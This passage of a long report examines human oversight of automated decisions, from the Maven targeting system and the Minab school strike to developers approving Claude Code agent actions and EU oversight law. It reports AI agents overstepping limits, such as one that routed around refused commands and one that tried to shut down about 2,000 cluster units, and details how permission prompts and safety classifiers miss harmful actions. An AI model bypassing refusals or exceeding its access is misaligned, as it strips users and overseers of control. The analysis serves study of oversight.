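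A targeteer who thought Maven looked for stale records therefore had little reason to look for them herself, and Palantir could assume that the military had checked its records before entering them. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that the government remains primarily responsible for data quality, but that staff often come to understand a tool in a way that differs from the terms of its contract.

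Here the reviewer believes that the check has already happened. This differs slightly from the volunteer's dilemma, in which a reviewer knows that a file may go unchecked and hopes that a colleague will do the work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date, and checking a record takes an hour. If staff think Maven has already caught 95% of the outdated records, they expect 1,000 hours of checking to find only one more. If Maven doesn't look for outdated records at all, all 20 remain, and the same work would find one every 50 hours on average. The mistaken belief makes checking look one-twentieth as productive as it is.

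A careful, well-meaning person could make this mistake, and ordinary use of the software wouldn't correct it. When no warning appears on the screen, the reviewer can't tell whether Maven ran a check that detected no problem or ran no check.

The same mistake may have happened earlier. The analyst who logged the changes in 2019 could reasonably have thought that recording them was enough to warn whoever needed to know, while people using the main database could have thought that any important change would appear there. Nobody has reported what any of them believed.

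Palantir and the military don't seem equally responsible for the misunderstanding. The contract apparently supports Palantir, and the military had the records and the authority to strike. But several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, and some of its staff with high-level clearances work inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa, keeping the software running. If these employees knew that users expected a check Maven didn't perform, they were well placed to correct the mistake, though no public evidence indicates that they knew.

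After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. This shows the check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier. The feature could also encourage staff to trust Maven more. It can't flag a school if none of the data it receives contradicts the military label, and the 2019 note was in a disconnected system. A simpler precaution would be to require every target file to list the date of its newest image and the name of the person who last confirmed the building's use. An empty field would show that nobody had done the check.

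### Old data, AI or haste

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had fed stale data into Maven. Military Times reports that the Ukrainian drone maker Ihor Matviyuk reached a similar conclusion, though he thought the main problem was how close the school was to a military site. The UN mission's finding that the US aimed at the school building itself counts against that explanation.

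The former officials seem right about where the error began, since the label was wrong before Maven received it. No published account claims that Maven misidentified an image of the school as a barracks. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but that weakness probably had little to do with Minab.

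But the data doesn't explain why nobody caught the error. A list of military sites in a large country will always contain some old records, and later reviewers are there partly to find them. Officials involved in the inquiry believe that staff relied too much on Maven. If so, the software could have contributed to the deaths without malfunctioning. The evidence for this is weaker than the headlines suggest. The officials described what "some" personnel expected, and it isn't public whether any of those people handled the Minab file.

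Military Times also reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. A lawyer who starts from such a draft might be less likely to question the facts behind it, but no account has established that Claude drafted one for the school strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

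Others put more weight on political pressure for speed. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the assault began, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Planners also had a military reason to hit many targets at once, which was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from making quick decisions under attack, especially when a country starts the operation by choice.

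Reviewers might have missed the school in February 2026 because the military was preparing 1,000 strikes in a few days. But haste doesn't explain why the record had remained wrong since at least 2017. The military seems to have failed twice, first by not correcting the record when it had plenty of time, and then by leaving reviewers little time to notice the error.

If the US had struck the mislabeled building at night, it would probably have destroyed an empty school. Civilian-harm specialists develop lower-risk options like this, but they can do so only if someone tells them about the target.

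### What human approval establishes

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, has said that AI systems help staff process information quickly, while humans keep final authority over what to attack and when. Amodei has also said that a human makes the final decision, and no published evidence contradicts either of them.

If they are right, somebody had formal authority to reject the target, and nobody can excuse the strike by claiming that a machine acted alone. But their statements don't identify who approved the school, what that person read, or how long they had to read it. They also don't establish that the person had effective authority. A commander under orders to deliver 1,000 targets could probably have removed one, but he needed some reason to doubt it.

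Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Centcom, said at a panel discussion in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible". Holding the commander responsible could be fair if he accepted a pace that made checking impossible. But if he received one wrong file that every earlier reviewer had endorsed, punishing only him could make him a moral crumple zone and would protect whoever set the timetable, cut the civilian-harm team or left the analyst's note unread.

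The UN mission described the fault as recklessness. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That finding seems hard to reconcile with officials' account that reviewers felt confident the site was military.

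Both could be true, because different people within "the US" may have known different things. Senior officers might have known that some target records were old and that nobody was checking them properly, without suspecting a problem with this building's record. The reviewers might have been confident about the building without knowing how old its record was. A criminal court would still have to find an individual who was aware of the risk and went ahead. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

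### Inquiries without a published answer

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that Centcom chose the investigator, a general from outside the command. Using an outside general gave the inquiry some independence, but Centcom was still responsible for investigating its own strike.

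CNN reported in July that the military had completed two damage reviews within a week and confirmed that US forces hit the school. The Pentagon never authorised the usual third review, which would have examined the causes. Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes CNN's unnamed source as saying that Centcom had blocked anyone from looking into the matter. If that is true, the military also concealed a failure that had probably begun as diffused responsibility. The separate investigation that Hegseth announced did go ahead, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* notes that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike.

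Officials told Bloomberg in September that this investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon said it was still under way. Newsweek reported that the findings remained unreleased on November 26.

Congress has learned little more. On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified the target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing the investigation. Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. He also described the school as "located on an active [Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps] cruise missile base", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. The satellite images of the dividing walls show that this description is misleading at best, and the UN mission found no evidence of military use at the school.

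News accounts of the inquiry don't name anyone who has faced discipline or charges. Meanwhile, according to Military Times, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a memo in March that made Maven an official programme and pushed every branch of the military to adopt it by September.

The UN mission can't start prosecutions, though national or international courts can use its findings. The White House dismissed its report, and the mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev. In November an Iranian vice-president said his government had submitted evidence to courts in the US and four European countries and was considering going to the International Criminal Court. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that some of the lawsuits were still awaiting registration. Countries generally have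 immunity from lawsuits in each other's courts, so the courts may never consider who approved the target.

A Tehran court heard the families' lawsuit on November 24, according to *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. Survivors and parents testified, but the US sent no representative and offered no defence. The judge had not yet reached a verdict and said he might hold a second session.

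## Developers approving the actions of AI coding agents

The Cigna doctors and the Minab target reviewers made decisions about other people's bills and lives. A programmer who works with an AI coding agent often has more to lose herself. She can refuse any action the agent proposes, and if it deletes her work, she has to rebuild it. If consequences make people careful, we would expect her to read what she approves.

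A coding agent edits code and runs commands, which can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. It shows the proposed action and waits for approval. There is a single reviewer, who is usually the person who wanted the work done.

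### Why people question plans more than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts to approve an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless and useful, a perfectly careful person would approve 97 of them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. People's settings are more revealing. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules covered practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of 16 people who use AI agents, found that only three read permission prompts carefully, while 13 chose "Always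 Allow" simply to get rid of them. This is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly answering the same kind of request.

Coding agents ask developers to approve plans far less often than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line. Even an expert may be unable to judge such a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

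Developers can also compare a plan with what they wanted, which they already know. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and asked why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

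Rejecting a plan also achieves more than refusing a single command, because the agent may respond to a refused command by looking for another way to do the same thing. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had tried to set.

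But the gap between 39% and 3% probably exaggerates the difference in attention, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a simpler design. Measuring how well they check commands requires showing them commands they should refuse.

### The planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, and they knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the command did nothing. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%).

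Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", a setting in which a second model decides whether the agent's actions may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. It allowed only six of the commands that people had refused.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
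| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 800 more than the person alone would have stopped, and six more than the classifier alone. To stop those six, 1,053 people would have had to answer prompts throughout their sessions.

If people's mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They refused six, perhaps because some dangerous commands are hard for anyone to recognise. As with the paired nurses, adding a second checker helped less than that checker's own success rate would suggest.

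Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but Anthropic's article doesn't state whether each tester saw the dangerous command at a random point in the session. If the timing wasn't random, people who clicked quickly could be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50 prompts. Even the early refusal rate is very low, so fatigue within a session can't be the main problem.

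The study also planted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's classifier is more selective. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, it wrongly blocked 0.4%, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

A more serious objection is that the testers had nothing to lose, because they were working in an environment set up for the study that held none of their own code. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of those who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. That is sensible, since a deletion there does little damage. Some testers may have recognised the command as dangerous and approved it because they didn't think it could hurt anyone. The study therefore can't show how often people would approve the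 same command on a computer that holds their own work.

However, having nothing to lose doesn't always make people this careless. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People asked to approve or deny each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, even though the money and the bank account were imaginary.

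Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They answered only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should have been rejected. A developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts for every dangerous one. Yan's results also show that people don't always use the authority they keep. Another group of participants could set rules in advance, and for 81% of the rules they chose to have the assistant ask each time. When it asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far.

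### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use, where people did have something to lose. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

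These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose that five sessions in every 1,000 contain serious harm in either mode. If the systems flag 80 of the manual sessions and 208 of the automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares come out at

5 / 80 = 6.3% and 5 / 208 = 2.4%

even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

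People also choose their mode according to the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will involve more databases where a mistake would matter. A broad rule may also have let some commands in those sessions run without anyone seeing them.

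Finally, a model did the grading, and Anthropic sells the product. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but that doesn't solve the problem of which sessions it compared. The figures are good evidence that serious harm gets through manual approval in real work, but much weaker evidence that auto mode would have prevented it.

### Care when the loss is one's own

Survey evidence is mixed on whether people take more care when more is at stake. Findings from Salerno and colleagues support the view that they do. In their survey, 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 70% said they watch the agent more closely when the work is important or risky. Over half said they would never give an agent full administrator rights.

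In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also approved more without close review than other developers for six of the seven types.

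The link between learning about accidents and being careless probably comes from something else, such as relying heavily on agents or being honest about one's habits, rather than from one causing the other. But the result is evidence against the idea that warning developers about the danger is enough.

The two surveys can both be right, since someone can look harder at deletions than at other commands and still approve most of them at a glance. Deadlines also affect how closely people check. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of the code. Missing the deadline would have been a certain and immediate loss, while a harmful command was only a possibility.

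Clicking through may even be reasonable for a developer who bears the whole loss. Suppose her time is worth $60 an hour and she needs 30 seconds to examine a command properly, which costs her 50 cents. If one command in 10,000 would destroy $2,000 worth of her work, examining each one saves her at most

$2,000 / 10,000 = 20 cents

on average, so it isn't worth her while. Now suppose the same bad command would also cost her customers $18,000. Examining commands would then save everyone together up to $2 each, four times what it costs, but her own share of that would still be 20 cents. (I made up these figures, but any rare accident that falls mostly on others will produce the same pattern.)

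This second case is common. About half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey worked with sensitive data, 38% on live systems and 32% on safety-critical ones. Inside a company, the loss can also fall on colleagues. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of the company's computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended other training jobs, but the classifier stopped it.

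The coding case limits the view that consequences produce care, but doesn't refute it. A personal loss motivates someone to check only if it is likely enough to justify the effort and they can tell which decisions carry the risk. With approval prompts, the loss is often too unlikely to justify checking each one, and the risky ones are hard to identify.

People seem to be more careful when others will notice a mistake quickly. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks each comment Claude drafts on a colleague's work before sending it. A manager at Garner Health won't let the agent send messages or emails without approval. A clumsy message would embarrass either of them the same day, whereas a customer whose data leaks may never learn which prompt led to the leak. These are only a few satisfied customers,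 chosen by the seller, but their behaviour fits what psychologists have found about people who expect an audience to question them.

### Code review

Software companies already have a procedure for questioning a developer's work, called code review. A colleague reads new code before it joins the shared version and can ask the author to explain or change it. This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) likens it to a social contract in which engineers feel answerable to their team. When a language model reviews the code instead, engineers answer mainly to their own professional standards.

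*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies about how they expected code review to change over the next five years. Nearly half expected to spend more time on reviews, and only 23% expected to spend less. Many thought AI would handle the routine checks, and one expected to review both the code and the AI's review of it. The paper points out that developers remain formally accountable while tools that can't bear responsibility do part of the evaluation. Some respondents wanted to keep human reviewers partly to protect the company from lawsuits. That is a poor reason if reviewers don't have time to understand the code, because they would be there mostly to take the blame.

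In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce, and only 21% relied on another developer to review it.

Code review, however good, would miss much of what an agent does. If the agent uploads a password to a public website while fixing a bug, the finished code may show no sign of it. The developer is supposed to catch the upload at the approval prompt, but developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful with prompts. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited the agent's actions. Without a record, colleagues can't ask about the upload because they don't know it happened.

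### When a classifier approves

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, except for people who had already chosen a different setting. In October it announced a similar change for most of its other Claude apps. For most users, human approval is now the exception. The agent returns to the user if the classifier blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session.

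Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, which covers how to determine what a command would actually do and what counts as the user's permission. Users can change which systems the classifier treats as trusted, what it blocks and what exceptions it allows. More than twenty blocking rules are included by default. Company administrators can also add absolute bans or turn auto mode off. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Edits to files inside the project bypass the classifier.

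Someone also has to decide how cautious the classifier should be. The first stage of Anthropic's original design was a quick filter that wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. A second stage reconsidered the actions the filter had blocked, which cut the wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission for something drastic.

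Anthropic had good reasons for the second stage, since developers who are constantly blocked tend to switch protection off. But it made that trade-off for everyone who uses the default, and much of the loss from a miss falls on users and the people they serve. Anthropic can lose customers and its reputation, so it isn't in the same position as the benefit office's committee. Still, some of the authority once held by the developer has moved to a company that doesn't see her project.

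Anthropic's security documentation makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before they approve them. That rule suits Manual mode, but in auto mode most actions run without the user's approval, so it is less clear who is responsible when the classifier fails to block a harmful action. A developer can fairly be held responsible for giving the agent access to a live database, her employer for letting her, and Anthropic for the classifier's rules. If each blames the others, the result is an accountability gap, which the classifier can't fill because it faces no consequences for its mistakes.

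Amazon puts the responsibility on whoever deploys the agent. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, who thinks people who are repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions will soon do it badly. Under his alternative, "accountability end to end", each agent has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a particular person. Brandwine considers himself responsible if his agent's script causes an outage. Hembree points out that Amazon also sells AI agents and benefits commercially when customers drop manual checks.

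Brandwine's rule seems fair where the developer chose the agent's task and its access, because she had time to think about those decisions. It is less fair if her employer set the agent's permissions and required her to use it. The rule also requires someone to read the logs and ask questions.

A classifier has an advantage over many tired reviewers because anyone with access can test it on the same commands and then fix what it misses for every user. But because all users rely on the same classifier, an attacker who finds a gap can use it against any of them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found that an early version missed 81% of the actions that went too far on deliberately ambiguous tasks, though it stresses that real work is different.

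The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he notes that the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubts that any version could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to run a helper program that secretly steals data.

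### What people should still review

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. It also warned in an earlier article that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of such systems. Its documentation advises people working with untrusted material to check suggested commands and any changes to critical files.

This advice gives the most dangerous decisions to the kind of reviewer who stopped 13.6% of the planted commands. It could still be right, because a developer who knows that every command in the next ten minutes will touch a customer database is better placed to review them than a tester who has just approved 50 harmless ones. But if she leaves Manual mode on all day to be safe, she will probably start approving commands without checking them, like everyone else.

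Developers would also make better decisions if they had more information about what a command does. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and reports what it did. A model that read these reports let far less harm through than approvers that saw only the text of the command. A person could use the same reports. The command "make clean" deletes temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, and a developer is much more likely to refuse it if the prompt lists the files it would delete.

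## The European Union's legal duties of human oversight

The European Union requires human oversight for a long list of AI systems, whereas a developer can usually choose which of her coding agent's actions to check. American laws on insurance denials mostly specify who must make the decision, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers what the reviewer needs to do the job. An older EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

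### What providers and deployers owe the reviewer

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Some are safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts. Others serve purposes listed in an annex, such as ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or deciding who gets public benefits, so the annex would cover the benefit office's model.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer. The law firm Taylor Wessing quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. In the benefit office, the deployer is the city rather than the caseworker.

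*Article 14* of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

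*Article 26* requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

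These duties cover much of what a reviewer needs for effective authority. A stop button that doesn't work would breach Article 14, and a city that gave its caseworkers no right to overrule the model would breach Article 26. But neither article mentions time for review. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to read each file, though the city would reply that Article 26 also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. The articles also don't expressly protect a caseworker from a bad appraisal for overruling the model too often.

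The duty on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because it requires only awareness of the bias. The students in Skitka's study underrated their computer aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could supply a clear screen, a good manual and an override button, and reviewers might still miss nine errors out of ten. Some deployers may do even less. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document their human oversight often point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. Such a chart doesn't show whether the people with formal authority can use it.

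The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification should rule out the kind of check in which one nurse told another what to expect, but two people comparing the same blurry photographs may still make the same mistake.

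EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate. If these authorities rely on a false match, they may arrest or deport the wrong person. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26 still forbids them to base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. They must also document each use in the police file and usually request approval within 48 hours, from either a judge or an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review.

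### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for the listed purposes on August 2, 2026, but a few days before that date the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Type of high-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
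|---|---|
| Listed purposes, such as benefits, credit and hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems first sold or used before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, even without a change |

The exemption for older systems covers every copy of a design, including copies sold later. If a company sells one copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, a bank could buy another in 2031 and have no duties to its reviewers under Articles 14 and 26, as long as the design has not changed significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to keep old designs unchanged, even those that make errors hard to notice.

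The Omnibus also relaxed a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must only take measures to support this. However, the Omnibus provides for European Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, which could clarify whether the "support" required by Article 26 includes time.

### A score that is already a decision

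Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" seems to let companies easily avoid this rule by having an employee approve each output and saying that a human decided.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how much each counted, saying these were trade secrets. It added that the lenders who bought its information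 made the actual decisions.

The court rejected this defence. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The remaining question was whether the score had a significant effect. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

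The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation of how the score worked, and the bank generally would not have had the information to give her one. This division of work could have created an accountability sink without anyone at the bank or SCHUFA intending it.

Article 22 therefore forbids such scoring, whether or not anyone complains, unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

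A company can still argue that a human decided, but it can no longer do so just by pointing to the employee who had the last word. The argument depends on how heavily that employee relies on the machine. Judge Drozd took a similar view of the Cigna doctors, though he was interpreting what a health plan had promised its members.

The ruling leaves unclear how heavily a bank must rely on a score before Article 22 applies. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the ruling rests on a factual finding about what banks did with low scores, and "almost all" is not a precise threshold. How often loan officers follow the score is also ambiguous evidence of whether they review applications. Suppose that 5 of every 100 applicants with low scores are good risks. An officer who examines every file carefully would refuse 95 applicants, and one who examines none would refuse all 100. A court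 would learn more from what each officer read than from this small difference in refusal rates. If courts looked only at the rates, a bank might try to escape Article 22 by approving a few low scorers at random.

Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duty now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. The agency is the one that can explain and correct the score, though the duty may seem unfair to it because it can't make a bank's staff read anything else.

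The reasoning also applies outside credit. On the day of the ruling, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner said that AI systems often do similar preparatory work. If the benefit office's caseworkers accept almost every refusal the model recommends, a court might well treat the recommendation as the decision. The city would then need a law that authorised such automated decisions and protected claimants. The cleaner could demand human intervention, but it would help her only if the person had more than five minutes to review her case.

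The AI Act has an exemption that resembles SCHUFA's argument. A system for one of the listed purposes can fall outside the high-risk category if it does only preparatory or narrow procedural work and doesn't materially influence the outcome. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider makes this assessment itself, but under the Omnibus it must still document the assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it.

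The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI Act's new timetable took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Who pays when oversight fails

The AI Act penalises "operators", which include providers and deployers. Under Article 99, a company that breaches the oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms. An employee who reviews outputs for a hospital or a bank is not a deployer, although a doctor in private practice who buys a diagnostic system is one and could be fined herself.

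Placing the consequences on the organisation is sensible because it sets the quota, buys the system and decides who gets trained. This fits the controllability principle much better than prosecuting the reviewer. But the Act doesn't stop an employer from disciplining a reviewer, or a prosecutor from charging her under national law. It helps her mainly indirectly, since she could use Article 26 to argue that her employer never gave her the training or support she needed.

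Penalties are less certain for public bodies because each EU country decides whether and how much its own authorities can be fined. A city might therefore pay nothing for a breach that would cost a bank millions.

A fine also does little for the person harmed. Fines imposed by the EU's own AI Office, for example, go into the EU budget. The cleaner could complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. Article 86 would also entitle her to have the city explain the model's role in the decision to refuse her. For compensation, she would have to use another law. The GDPR allows people to claim damages for breaches, including breaches of its Article 22. Otherwise she would usually have to prove under national law that someone was at fault and that the fault caused her loss.

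In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI systems. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached certain duties, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal and withdrew it in 2025.

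Even if the directive had passed, it might not have helped the cleaner. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a human then made the harmful decision, on the theory that such harm is no harder to trace than any other. A caseworker's five-minute approval might therefore have been enough to exclude her case. The CJEU took nearly the opposite approach in SCHUFA a year later.

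The EU's revised product liability directive covers software sold from December 9, 2026. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defective product caused their harm, and courts can sometimes presume the defect or the causal link. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so a patient injured because of a faulty diagnostic system could use it, but someone who only lost a housing benefit could not.

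### The case against requiring a human

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks rules of this kind can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The evidence suggested to him that they mostly can't. If so, the requirement creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm by promising that a human will check it, and when the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the human.

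Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that one is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

The AI Act avoids part of this criticism. Oversight is only one of its requirements, alongside duties on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 describes it as particularly relevant to risks that remain despite the other requirements. A provider therefore can't lawfully sell an inaccurate system just because a human will check it. But the Act doesn't expressly require a deployer to prove, before relying on its reviewers, that they can catch the system's mistakes. That requirement is the part of Green's proposal that would matter most to the benefit office.

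### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested Green's assumption on people with medical training in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in November. The 48 participants were 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system.

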